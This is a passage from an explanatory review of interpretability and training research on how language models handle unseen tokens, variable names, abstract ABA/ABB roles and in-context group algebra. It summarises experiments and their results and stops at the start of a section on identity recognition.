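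The changes also helped a little with ordinary text. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added them to GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, which required 288 extra parameters. When they trained it on Wikipedia articles, the changes lowered its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 16.83 to 16.40. Some heads in the standard pretrained GPT-2 already had matrices with a strong diagonal, so ordinary training can produce something similar to adding a multiple of I. The negative result about copying applies to the beginning of training in a model with only an attention layer. It explains why copying new symbols is hard to learn, but doesn't prove that larger models can't learn it.

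### When unseen symbols become indistinguishable

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that the ability to copy isn't enough if a prompt contains several unseen symbols. They trained transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The models had to write out each reasoning step, which meant repeating the symbols. The symbols in the test came from a set of 100 tokens that were in the vocabulary but never occurred in training.

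The standard transformer failed even when only the symbol in the question was new. In its reasoning, it replaced the unseen token with a familiar one or left it out, and it often concluded that a true statement was false. A model with a shortcut for copying, similar to adding bI, could handle one new symbol when trained with a pool of 9,600 symbols. With pools of 600 or 2,400, it could do this early in training but later lost the ability. It failed at every pool size when all the symbols in a problem were new.

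The reason is that the vectors for unseen tokens become almost identical during training. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final vector with an output vector for that token. Training lowers the scores of tokens that are never correct, and it changes all their output vectors in much the same way. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, also shrinks the differences between them. Lazić and colleagues proved that one training step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most:

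1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, r the maximum length of the model's final vector, and p the highest probability the model gives to either token on any training example. Once the model fits its data well, p is close to zero, so the factor is below 1 and the vectors move closer together. The proof is for gradient descent, but the researchers observed the same collapse in experiments with AdamW, the more complex method that developers commonly use.

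Many models, including these, use the same vectors for input and output, so two unseen names also have similar input vectors. If P and Q are both unseen, the prompt `P = 7; Q = 3; print(P)` is hard for the model to distinguish from `P = 7; P = 3; print(P)`. A copying shortcut can't help much, because the vector it copies hardly identifies the name.

When Lazić and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values, which are easy to tell apart, the models could handle problems in which every symbol was new. This confirms that the trained embeddings caused much of the difficulty with new symbols. But freezing the embeddings of small models trained on web text made them considerably worse at predicting the text, because embeddings normally store useful information about words.

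### An ability that disappears during training

Even if unseen symbols are easy to tell apart, a model may not be able to use them. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing embeddings with random vectors. They call a model's ability to do a task when one or more of the words have random embeddings structural in-context learning, because the model has to rely on the structure of the sentence or the task.

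English speakers can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective in "the gluck is wug". To see whether models can do this, Anand and colleagues used the MultiBERTs, a set of language models with published snapshots from throughout their training. They trained a simple classifier on ordinary text to distinguish nouns from adjectives by the activations in layer 7. They applied it to sentences of the form "The [noun] is [adjective]", with random vectors in place of the noun and adjective. The classifier's accuracy rose early in the models' training but fell to chance by the end.

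During training, the embeddings come to encode each word's part of speech. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", where a word's position implies a different part of speech from its usual one, the classifier increasingly followed the word rather than the position. Anand and colleagues also trained a small model on an artificial version of the task. The embeddings of its nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from the random vectors. The model lost its ability to handle random vectors at the same time as part of speech became readable from the embeddings. Once the embeddings supply this information, training puts less pressure on later layers to infer it from the sentence, and those layers are never trained on vectors that lack it.

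The classifier in the MultiBERTs experiment learned from known words, so it might miss information that the model represents differently for unknown ones. A second experiment avoids this problem. Pythia-1.4B had to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", where Y and Z were letters and X was a random vector. The researchers compared the probabilities of Z and Y. Accuracy again rose early in training and then fell, this time to below chance. The model had come to give Y a higher probability than Z, perhaps because it was simply copying what followed "All X are" earlier in the prompt, but the researchers didn't trace the mechanism. When X was a letter too, accuracy became almost perfect.

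In the artificial task, the model could lose the ability to infer the part of speech of random vectors from context but keep it for known words. If a few words were very common and most were rare, it also failed on the rare ones. Stronger weight decay didn't prevent this.

Anand and colleagues see a link to glitch tokens, which, according to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), occur too rarely in training to form a stable embedding. Some otherwise capable models can't repeat such a token on request, although repeating it doesn't require knowing what it means. The fading of structural in-context learning would explain why these models can't make up for a poor embedding. According to Lazić and colleagues, training also teaches a model not to output such tokens and makes the tokens resemble one another. This resemblance helps in finding them, and *MUTANT* (2025) describes adding dummy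 tokens that never occur in training, averaging their embeddings, and searching for real tokens nearby.

### Resetting the embeddings

If models lose the ability because they come to rely on their embeddings, one remedy is to make the embeddings unreliable. Active forgetting, a method from research on multilingual models, does this by replacing all embeddings with new random ones at regular intervals during training. Anand and colleagues replaced them every 1,000 steps in their artificial task. The other layers had to learn to work with vectors that carried no information, and the model became almost perfect on random vectors. However, it could no longer store lasting information about words in its embeddings.

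They therefore tried temporary forgetting, in which the resets stop after an early phase of training. Common words could then acquire informative embeddings, while the model continued to use context for rare and unseen ones. Temporary forgetting worked less well on Lazić and colleagues' logic problems, which require the model to write out the symbols repeatedly. A standard transformer lost the ability to handle unseen symbols once the resets stopped. A transformer with the copying shortcut kept it, except when trained on the smallest pool of symbols. Its embeddings for unseen symbols collapsed again, to an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction), but the model attended sharply enough to use the remaining differences.

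Anand and colleagues also repaired an already trained model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors at each step, and restored the original embeddings afterwards. Its accuracy on the syllogism with an unseen X rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with letters hardly changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance.

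The fine-tuning text didn't teach syllogisms, so GPT-2 probably already had the inference pattern but couldn't apply it to an unfamiliar vector. However, only one of the three terms was unfamiliar, and the model never had to output it.

### One placeholder for every new word

In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead used the same token for every new word. They collected five sentences with the same uncommon word, such as "ski", and replaced the word with a placeholder. The model learned to predict each sentence from the ones before it. The next five sentences used the same placeholder for another word. The placeholder's embedding therefore couldn't store the meaning of any particular word, but it could signal that the meaning had to come from the context.

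One study trained small models from scratch on 5.8 to 7.8 million tokens, roughly the amount of language a child hears in a year. It then tested whether a model could match a sentence to one of four new words, each with four example sentences. The small models were right 72% of the time on speech to children and 77% on a more varied collection. Llama-3 8B, which had trained on far more text, reached 71% and 78%.

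The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, but changed only the vectors for two special tokens, the placeholder and a separator between sentences. Accuracy on the varied collection rose from 78% to 87%. In a harder test, the model saw one example sentence for each of two new words, such as a noun and a verb, and had to decide which word fitted an unrelated sentence. Accuracy on this test rose from 64% to 83%.

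Since all the other weights stayed fixed, the model must already have had most of what it needed to use a new word. This fits the result for GPT-2 large. But some of the improvement may come from the new separator, because the unmodified model was given the invented word "dax" in a bulleted list. Llama-3 may also have been trained on some of the test words or sentences.

A single placeholder also can't distinguish between two new names in the same prompt. If it replaced both "blick" and "dorf", the running example would assign 7 and then 3 to the same name.

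### An architecture that ignores names

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, designed a transformer that can distinguish any number of names, within the limits of its computing budget, but can't treat one differently from another. It processes a separate copy of the prompt, called a stream, for each name. Applied to `blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)`, the method would produce these two streams:

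| Stream | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| "blick" | `THIS = 7; OTHER = 3; print(THIS)` |
| "dorf" | `OTHER = 7; THIS = 3; print(OTHER)` |

The same weights process every stream. To share information, the model averages the streams, but where a name appears, it uses the vector from that name's own stream. Each name's output score also comes from its own stream. Renaming the variables can only change the order of the streams, and an average doesn't depend on order. Işık and Li use this to prove that consistently renaming the variables in a prompt renames them the same way in the answer and changes nothing else. In symbols, M(f(x)) = f(M(x)), where M is the model, f is the renaming, and x is the prompt.

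The design was tested on a task in which the model had to find values that make a logical formula true. In one version of the training data, the variables always appeared in the same order. An ordinary transformer trained on this version solved only 41.6% of the test formulas, compared with 95.6% after training on the normal data. The new design solved 98.0% after training with the fixed order. An ordinary transformer trained with renamed variables reached 93.9%, so varied data achieved much of the same effect. After training on formulas with at most 5 variables, the new design was right about 95% of the time on longer formulas with up to 10.

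OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since replaced, did slightly better on this task, with 99.5% on a smaller sample of the same test. It did worse on formulas about sequences of events, with 81% compared to about 90%. Its solutions also depended heavily on the names, and with five variables, almost every renaming produced a different solution. Many formulas have several correct solutions, so a model can be accurate even if its solutions change with the names.

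The guarantee requires more computation for attention as the number of names grows. Işık and Li tested at most 10 names, whereas a real program may have hundreds. Someone also has to specify which tokens are interchangeable. Because every name needs a stream from the input, the model can't produce a new variable name in its answer.

### What a slot needs, and what current models provide

For a slot to accept any symbol, the model has to apply the same operations to all symbols and still tell them apart. Its later layers must also work without information from the embedding, and if the symbol belongs in the answer, the model needs a way to output it. Swaminathan and colleagues' clone-structured graph meets these conditions when it uses fast rebinding, because each symbol has its own column in the emission table. A transformer has to represent symbols as vectors, and the training that makes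 the vectors of known words informative can make those of unseen symbols useless.

Developers sometimes include unused tokens in a vocabulary so that others can assign meanings to them later. Lazić and colleagues examined 99 such tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the unused tokens' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01, so the unused tokens' embeddings were much less alike. The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were letters or adjectives, but took about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens.

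*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found problems with many more tokens in ten open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Between 12% and 20% of each model's vocabulary failed at least one of three tests: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. These tokens were not necessarily all rare in training, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. But the failures also affected more practical tasks. On a sample of failing tokens from five models, average accuracy was 39.5% for copying text that contained them and 52.6% for completing names in code. The paper cites reports of similar faults in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

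They then replaced each faulty token with a sequence of other tokens that spelled the same string. With the models' weights unchanged, 85% of the faulty tokens passed all three tests. Accuracy rose to 65.7% for copying and 68.3% for names in code. A model can often use a string split into well-trained tokens even if it can't handle the same string as one poorly trained token.

This is why "blick" is easier than an unseen token, but models can still fail on new names made of familiar pieces. In a preliminary experiment, Lazić and colleagues trained models on invented names of up to two, three, four or five letters, with each letter as a token. The models could handle new names of the same lengths, but accuracy fell on names one letter longer, and some models cut off the last letter. The models trained on names of up to four or five letters did even worse when two of the longer names began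 the same way, as "abcde" and "abcdf" do. Each letter had a well-trained embedding, but the models had trouble combining the letters into a representation that distinguished the whole names.

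## From particular tokens to abstract roles

To continue `wug dax wug, zam tiv` with "zam", a model has to recognise that the third item in each group repeats the first. Researchers call this pattern ABA and usually contrast it with ABB, as in `wug dax dax, zam tiv`, where the next word is "tiv". The unfinished group is the same in both prompts, so only the first group shows which rule applies.

### A test from infant research

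The task comes from experiments with 7-month-old infants that the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues published in 1999. For two minutes, the infants heard three-syllable sentences that followed one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". They then heard sentences made of new syllables, some with the same pattern ("wo fe wo") and some with a different one ("wo fe fe"). In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the sentences with the different pattern. Because the test syllables were new, the infants couldn't have relied on which syllables tend to follow each other. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants can learn rules with variables. They also argued that a common kind of simple neural network could not, because it adjusts its weights separately for each word, so what it learns about "ga" doesn't carry over to "wo".

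The finding about infants now looks doubtful. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months. The infants listened equally long to both kinds of sentence, and the data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant difference. The researchers used new recordings, with syllables that work in many languages, but as they point out, *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) had already found no effect with the original recordings.

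ABA and ABB are still useful for testing language models, because the logic of the task doesn't depend on what infants can do. But the task is narrow. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* notes that all the patterns in the infant experiments involve a repeated syllable. The main thing to detect is therefore which two items are the same.

### Three kinds of attention heads

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the task to Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. Their prompts contained two complete examples and a third that lacked its last item. With tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, it gave the right answer to 95% of 2,000 prompts. One prompt in the paper has these three lines:

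`iac^ilege^iac`

`ptest^yi^ptest`

`ks^ixe^`

The correct continuation is "ks". Fragments like these are ordinary entries in the vocabulary, so the tokens themselves are old, but the model has almost certainly never met them in these groups. Yang and colleagues propose that it finds the answer in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into roles. At the second "iac", such a head finds the first "iac", because the two tokens match. However, it doesn't copy the token. Its value vectors mainly represent an item's place within its example, so it writes something like "same as the first item", which is role A. It writes the same at the second "ptest".
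2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict the next role. They work at the final `^`, attend to the second "iac" and the second "ptest", and collect the role stored there. The result is that the next item should have role A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads turn the role back into a token. At the same final `^`, they look for the item with role A in the unfinished example, find "ks", and copy it.

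The first stage works because the tokens affect where the head attends, while the value vectors depend only on position. Suppose the value vector is (1, 0) for any item in first place and (0, 1) for any item in second place. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the first item and 0.1 to the second then writes (0.9, 0.1), whether the items are "iac" and "ilege" or "ptest" and "yi". If the examples were `ilege^iac^iac` and `yi^ptest^ptest`, most of the attention would go to the second item, so the head would write role B and the later stages would lead to "ixe".

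The attention patterns in Llama largely matched this account. The abstraction heads attended from the third item of an example to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. This pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first.

The symbolic induction heads in Llama seem to look up which role occupied the same place in earlier examples, rather than which role usually follows another. Yang and colleagues tested these two possibilities with longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCB. The heads' queries and keys fitted place within the example much better, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.73, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the preceding role. Despite the similar name, these heads seem to work differently from ordinary induction heads, which match the current token with an earlier one.

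Symbolic induction heads are also mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across the whole model, a head's symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.11 with its ordinary induction score, but 0.86 with its function vector score. Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from worked examples. The ABA task suggests one possible explanation of what function vector heads compute, at least for tasks that consist of a pattern of roles.

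### One token in two roles

To show that a head represents a role, researchers have to change the role without changing the token. Yang and colleagues did this with pairs of prompts such as the following:

| Rule | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

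In both prompts, the third items are "iac" and "ptest" and the answer is "ks". But "iac" has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second.

Yang and colleagues copied the output of a head at the third items from the ABB run into the ABA run. The tokens there are the same in both runs, so if the output represents only the token, the patch should change nothing. If it represents the role, the model should now complete `ks ixe` according to ABB and answer "ixe". This answer is wrong for both original prompts, so a patch that produces it can't simply have carried over a finished answer, a possibility that Kim's experiment with Tim and basketball didn't rule out.

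The effect of a patch is measured by how far it moves the model from "ks" towards "ixe". If L is a token's logit in the ordinary run and L* its logit in the patched run, the score is:

s = (L*(ixe) − L*(ks)) − (L(ixe) − L(ks))

For the symbolic induction heads, the researchers used the same pair of prompts but patched at the final `^` instead of the third items. For the retrieval heads, the rule has to stay the same while the token changes, so they used ABA examples in both prompts, swapped only the last two tokens, and patched from `ixe ks` into `ks ixe`.

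The effects appeared where the three-stage account predicts. Patching the role had an effect in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the final position. Patching the token had an effect in later layers, also at the final position. Relatively few heads had significant scores, and the three kinds of heads hardly overlapped.

Yang and colleagues also removed heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after they had removed almost all of the model's heads. The selected heads are therefore necessary for the correct answer, in addition to changing the answer in the predicted way when patched.

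The evidence is less direct for how "ks" gets its role. Because "ks" appears only once before the answer, the model can't use matching tokens to identify it as the item that will repeat. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds the role to the vector at "ks", much as it adds a binding ID to a name. The retrieval heads' keys at "ks" and "ixe" reflected roles more strongly than tokens, which supports this assumption.

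### How abstract the roles are

The abstraction heads' outputs still depended partly on the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues compared the similarity of the heads' outputs across prompts with the similarity expected if they represented only roles or only tokens. For the abstraction heads, the correlation was 0.56 with roles and 0.24 with tokens. For the symbolic induction heads, it was 0.69 and 0.03. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was still over 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of each output represents the rule in the same way for all tokens.

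The swap of roles can't distinguish between an abstract variable and a label for a position. In both ABA and ABB, A is always the first item and B the second, so copying "role B" from one prompt to another has the same effect as copying "take the second item". Dai and colleagues had already found that models label items by their order in a list. A position label would still be abstract in one important sense, because any token can occupy the position. But it would be simpler than representing "the item that comes back" regardless of its position.

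Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, and these models were almost perfect on the task with ten examples. Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly. They had very few significant abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. This fits the idea that the task requires these heads, but GPT-2 differs from the newer models in both size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show why it has so few.

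The researchers also tested analogies. In one task, `[ i j k ]` becomes `[ i j l ]`, and the model has to change `[ w x y ]` in the same way. In another, the model sees "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave" and has to give an antonym for "energetic". All three stages appeared in both tasks. For the word analogies, though, the heads' scores had low or even negative correlations with their scores on other relations and tasks, so different heads carried out the same general strategy. A model may therefore have several sets of heads that handle roles, each suited to certain relations.

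### Networks that learn nothing but the pattern

Llama's training data are too large and varied to show what caused these heads to develop. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Melody Zixuan Li and Taylor Webb, who also worked on the Llama study, trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB alone. Their main network was a 12-layer transformer, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. Each prompt had one worked example followed by two more tokens. For example, the answer to `tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22` is `tok22`.

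The network developed three symbol abstraction heads, all in its first layer, but neither of the other two kinds. Instead, it kept the two tokens of the unfinished group in separate sets of directions in the residual stream at the final position. The later layers rotated these directions according to the rule, so that the right token ended up where the output is read.

A simplified version needs only two numbers. Let a stand for the token with role A and b for the token with role B, and let the network store them as (a, b) and always read its answer from the second entry. Under ABB, it leaves the vector alone and reads b. Under ABA, it makes a quarter turn:

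(a, b) → (−b, a)

Now the second entry contains a. The network gets the right token without searching for it, as a retrieval head would.

Li and Webb tested this by training classifiers on prompts with one rule and applying them to prompts with the other. In layers 0 to 4, the classifiers' predictions matched the token's role perfectly, even when that gave the wrong answer. The predictions shifted in layers 5 and 6, and from layer 7 on they matched the correct answer perfectly. This is good evidence that the network turns roles into an answer in the middle layers. The claim that it does so by a rotation is an interpretation of the curved path the activations take from layer to layer.

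### The flip rate

To compare many networks, Li and Webb needed a single measure of whether a network uses roles. They averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. As in Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of binding IDs, the difference between these averages, r_ABA and r_ABB, isolates what the researchers want to change, here the rule. For a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation z at the third token in every layer:

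z ← z − r_ABA + r_ABB

For an ABB prompt, they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate means one fixed vector can change the role of any token. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network could represent the role at another position or in a form that doesn't respond to adding a vector.

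The flip rate depended strongly on the training data:

| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Tokens that always have the same role | Near 0% if all do | 98% if none do |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

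The networks trained on 200 prompts learned those prompts but failed on new ones, which is the least surprising result. The second row is more informative. If a token such as "tok49" only ever appears in role B, a network can recognise the ABB rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the others. Networks trained on such data were almost always right on new prompts of the same kind. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed because the shortcut now gave the wrong rule. With a much larger vocabulary, networks still succeeded even if every token had kept one role throughout training, presumably because comparing three tokens is easier than memorising the roles of thousands.

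In the last row, the two rules were ABA and ABB, but the ten were five-token patterns such as ABABA and ABCCC. The longer patterns may therefore have contributed to the increase.

Networks with small vocabularies could also develop roles later. With 50 tokens, the 12-layer transformer reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%. The flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A tiny two-layer transformer took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger network found first. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also found that two layers were enough for a model to learn an abstract template from sequences that followed it.

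The late appearance of roles seems to contradict the results of Anand and colleagues, whose models first gained and then lost the ability to infer a word's part of speech from its position. The data may explain the difference. An embedding can store a word's usual part of speech, but in Li and Webb's main task, a token had role A in one prompt and role B in the next, so its embedding could not store its role.

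### A network without attention

Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might seem necessary for roles. One version used the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and another gave every position its own MLP weights. Both had a flip rate of 100%. A third version, which replaced the multiplication of queries and keys with a small network, had a flip rate of about 90%.

Finally, they trained a feed-forward network with no attention, which received the embeddings of all the tokens at once. Its flip rate was 100% in all five training runs. It reached its highest accuracy after about 40,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

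This doesn't contradict Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof that such networks can't tell CC from CD if C and D never occurred in training. The proof is about new tokens, whereas Li and Webb tested new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary. In this experiment, there were 10,000 tokens and 5 million training prompts with four different tokens each, so a token appeared in about 2,000 prompts on average, and training could adjust the network's response to each token. But there are about 20 quadrillion possible prompts, so almost every test prompt was new, and memorising the training prompts would not have helped.

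Both results can therefore be true. A feed-forward network can learn to compare any two tokens that appear often in its training data, but the proof rules out a comparison that also works for tokens that never appear there.

The networks also differ. The one in the proof has separate input weights for each symbol in each position, whereas Li and Webb's uses the same embedding for a token wherever it appears, so the proof may not apply to it. Testing Li and Webb's network on unseen tokens would settle the question, but they did not do this.

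The same distinction applies to their second task, which is closer to the "blick" prompt. Given a sequence such as `Alice friendly Bob tall Bob`, the network has to answer "tall". The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens and a new pairing each time. When Li and Webb exchanged the binding IDs, both the transformer and the feed-forward network gave the other attribute 100% of the time. For the transformer, this rate fell to 44% when every token was always a name or always an attribute, and to 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens. The test entities had not been used to calculate the binding IDs, but they had appeared in the network's training data.

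### Where the roles come from

In these small networks, the roles come from training on data in which no token could stand for a role by itself. The architecture affected how quickly the roles developed, but none of the features that Li and Webb removed was essential. Yang and colleagues had suggested that two of these features might help: comparing queries with keys, and keeping both separate from the values that a head copies. They may still help, since the feed-forward network needed twice as many steps.

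The prompt determines only that "iac" has role A and which of the known rules applies. Vectors averaged over one set of prompts also work on other prompts with other tokens, so the vector for the role already exists. This is close to what Swaminathan and colleagues call rebinding, in which new symbols fill the slots of a stored template. The small networks had to choose between ABA and ABB, the same two rules they were trained on, so their success is not evidence that a network can infer a new rule.

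The origin of the roles is less certain in large models. Li and Webb reproduced only the first of the three stages in their networks, and they suspect that the other two require a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which one applies. Llama's training text may have provided both. English has many ABA phrases, such as "day by day" and "face to face", and refrains, lists and code contain longer repeating patterns. Whether such text taught Llama its roles is unknown. Researchers could test this on a smaller model by withholding the training signal wherever a phrase completes an ABA or ABB pattern, as Şahin and colleagues did for copying, and checking whether abstraction heads still develop.

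## Names whose meaning must be worked out from equations

The prompt `blick = 7; dorf = 3; print(blick)` states the value of each name. In school algebra, students often have to work out what a letter stands for from the equations that contain it. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on problems more like the algebra ones in *In-Context Algebra*. Each prompt is a list of equations between letters, such as `km=m,mm=p,pm=`, and the model has to complete the last one. No equation gives a letter a value. The letters also change meaning from one prompt to the next, so their embeddings can't store what they mean.

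### A group with three elements

The equations describe groups. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set. The operation must follow three laws:

- It is associative, which means that (xy)z = x(yz).
- One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged. If e is the identity, then ex = xe = x.
- Every element has an inverse, and the two combine to give the identity.

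These laws imply a fourth, the cancellation law: if xy = xz, then y = z. Combining x with different elements therefore gives different results. In a table of all the products, every element appears exactly once in each row and each column.

This is enough to solve `km=m,mm=p,pm=` for a group that consists of k, m and p. Since km = m, k must be the identity. The column for m already contains m (from km) and p (from mm), so the remaining product in that column, pm, must be k. The same reasoning gives the whole table, with the left letter of each product in the first column:

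| | k | m | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **k** | k | m | p |
| **m** | m | p | k |
| **p** | p | k | m |

This group works like a clock with three hours, where k, m and p move the hand by 0, 1 and 2 hours. In another prompt, m might be the identity, which would make `mk=k` correct.

### Letters without a fixed meaning

Earlier experiments with groups gave each element its own fixed token throughout training. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that small networks trained this way learn an algorithm based on representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes group elements as matrices. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, came closer to the problem of new names. Their models computed z = ax + by modulo p (the remainder after division by p), with a and b differing between tasks. A model therefore had to infer the rule from the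 prompt, but each number kept the same token in every task.

In Todd and colleagues' experiment, the letters have no fixed meaning. Their main model has 4 layers with 8 attention heads each, and its vocabulary is 16 letters, the equals sign and the comma. Each training sequence contains 200 equations, which the researchers call facts. To create a sequence, they chose one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total, randomly assigned a different letter to each element, and listed randomly chosen products. The training groups were the cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements, which work like adding hours on a clock, and three dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, a square and a pentagon.

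The models can't have memorised a table for every assignment of letters, because there are about 29 billion ways to assign 16 letters to the elements of a ten-element group, and the models usually needed fewer than 10 million training sequences to learn the task. For a three-element group there are only 3,360 ways, so training probably included most of them.

Many questions don't require algebra, because the same fact occurs earlier in the prompt. A model can answer about 90% of the questions by copying when the prompt has 200 facts, and 45% when it has 50. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested the model on prompts from which they had removed the fact being asked about and its reverse. If the question was `pm=`, neither `pm=k` nor `mp=k` appeared. Accuracy on these held-out questions stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly and ended near 100%.

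Larger groups required more facts. Accuracy became almost perfect at around 200 facts for the ten-element dihedral group and at 75 to 100 for the smaller dihedral groups. In the three-element group, accuracy began to fall after 25 facts, possibly because this group has only nine products, so a long training prompt would almost never have left one out.

### Five ways to find the answer

Todd and colleagues considered five strategies that could produce correct answers. The examples in the table below use a clock with four hours, on which q, r, s and t move the hand by 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours.

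| Strategy | Facts in the prompt | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | `rs=t` | `rs=` | t |
| Commutative copying | `sr=t` | `rs=` | t |
| Identity recognition | `qt=t` | `qr=` | r |
| Cancellation | `rr=s,rt=q,ts=r` | `rs=` | t |
| Associative composition | `tt=s,rt=q,qt=t` | `rs=` | t |

Commutative copying reverses the order of the two letters. It always works in cyclic groups but can fail in dihedral ones, because turning a triangle and then flipping it can give a different result from flipping it and then turning it. In identity recognition, `qt=t` implies that q is the identity, so qr must be r.

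Cancellation works by elimination:

1. The candidates are all letters that occur in a fact together with r or s. Here they are q, r, s and t.
2. The facts `rr=s` and `rt=q` have r on the left, as the question does, so they rule out s and q.
3. The fact `ts=r` has s on the right, as the question does, so it rules out r.
4. Only t is left.

An induction head could not find this answer by copying what followed an equals sign, because t doesn't follow one anywhere in the prompt.

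In the last example, the model has to combine three facts to find rs. Since s = tt, the product rs is r(tt), which equals (rt)t by the associative law. The other two facts, rt = q and qt = t, reduce this to qt and then to t.

To estimate how much each strategy could contribute, Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each one and applied the programs in the order of the table. Each program received only the questions that the previous ones had not solved. The researchers also built separate test sets in which a particular strategy leads to the answer. The first two columns of figures below are averages over prompts of different lengths:

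| Strategy | Training questions it solves | Held-out questions it solves | Model's accuracy on its test set, 50 facts | The same, 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | – | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% | 76% |
| Associative composition | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60% | 40% |
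| All five | 90.4% | 84.7% | | |
| Model's actual accuracy | 92.4% | 87.3% | | |

The programs together come within 2 to 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy, but they show which questions a strategy could solve, and the model may solve the same questions in another way. The gap is also this small only if associative composition is counted as solving every question it could solve. If the model solves only about 60% of those questions, the strategies leave roughly 9 points of its held-out accuracy unexplained. Lucky guesses may explain some of this, since a model that has ruled out most of the candidates will often guess correctly among the rest.

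Adding layers did not fix the weakness in associative composition. Todd and colleagues trained models of several sizes, and those with a sufficiently wide residual stream answered at least 93% of held-out questions correctly. Their scores on associative questions ranged from 52% to 88%, and the model with eight layers did worse than the one with two. Perhaps the models did not learn this strategy well because only a few percent of training questions required it.

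### One head for copying

Todd and colleagues then used activation patching to find out which of these strategies the model uses. To test for copying, they patched the output of each attention head at the final equals sign, one head at a time, from a prompt that contained the answer into one where copying was impossible. Patching one head in the last layer raised the probability of the first prompt's answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08.

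The same head does most of the commutative copying, with an effect of 0.48. If the prompt contains both `kc=f` and `ck=f` and the question is `kc=`, the head attends to the answer in `kc=f`, the exact match. If the prompt contains only `ck=f`, the head attends to the answer there. It works much like an induction head, but it has to match a pair of letters.

The head also copies when it shouldn't. When the researchers added a false fact, so that the prompt contained both `kc=f` and `kc=j`, the head promoted both answers. In dihedral groups, where reversing the letters often changes the product, the token it promoted most was correct in only 32.5% of the cases with a reversed fact, but in 97% of cases that token was the one the head attended to most. Other parts of the model have to correct such errors.

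### Finding the identity

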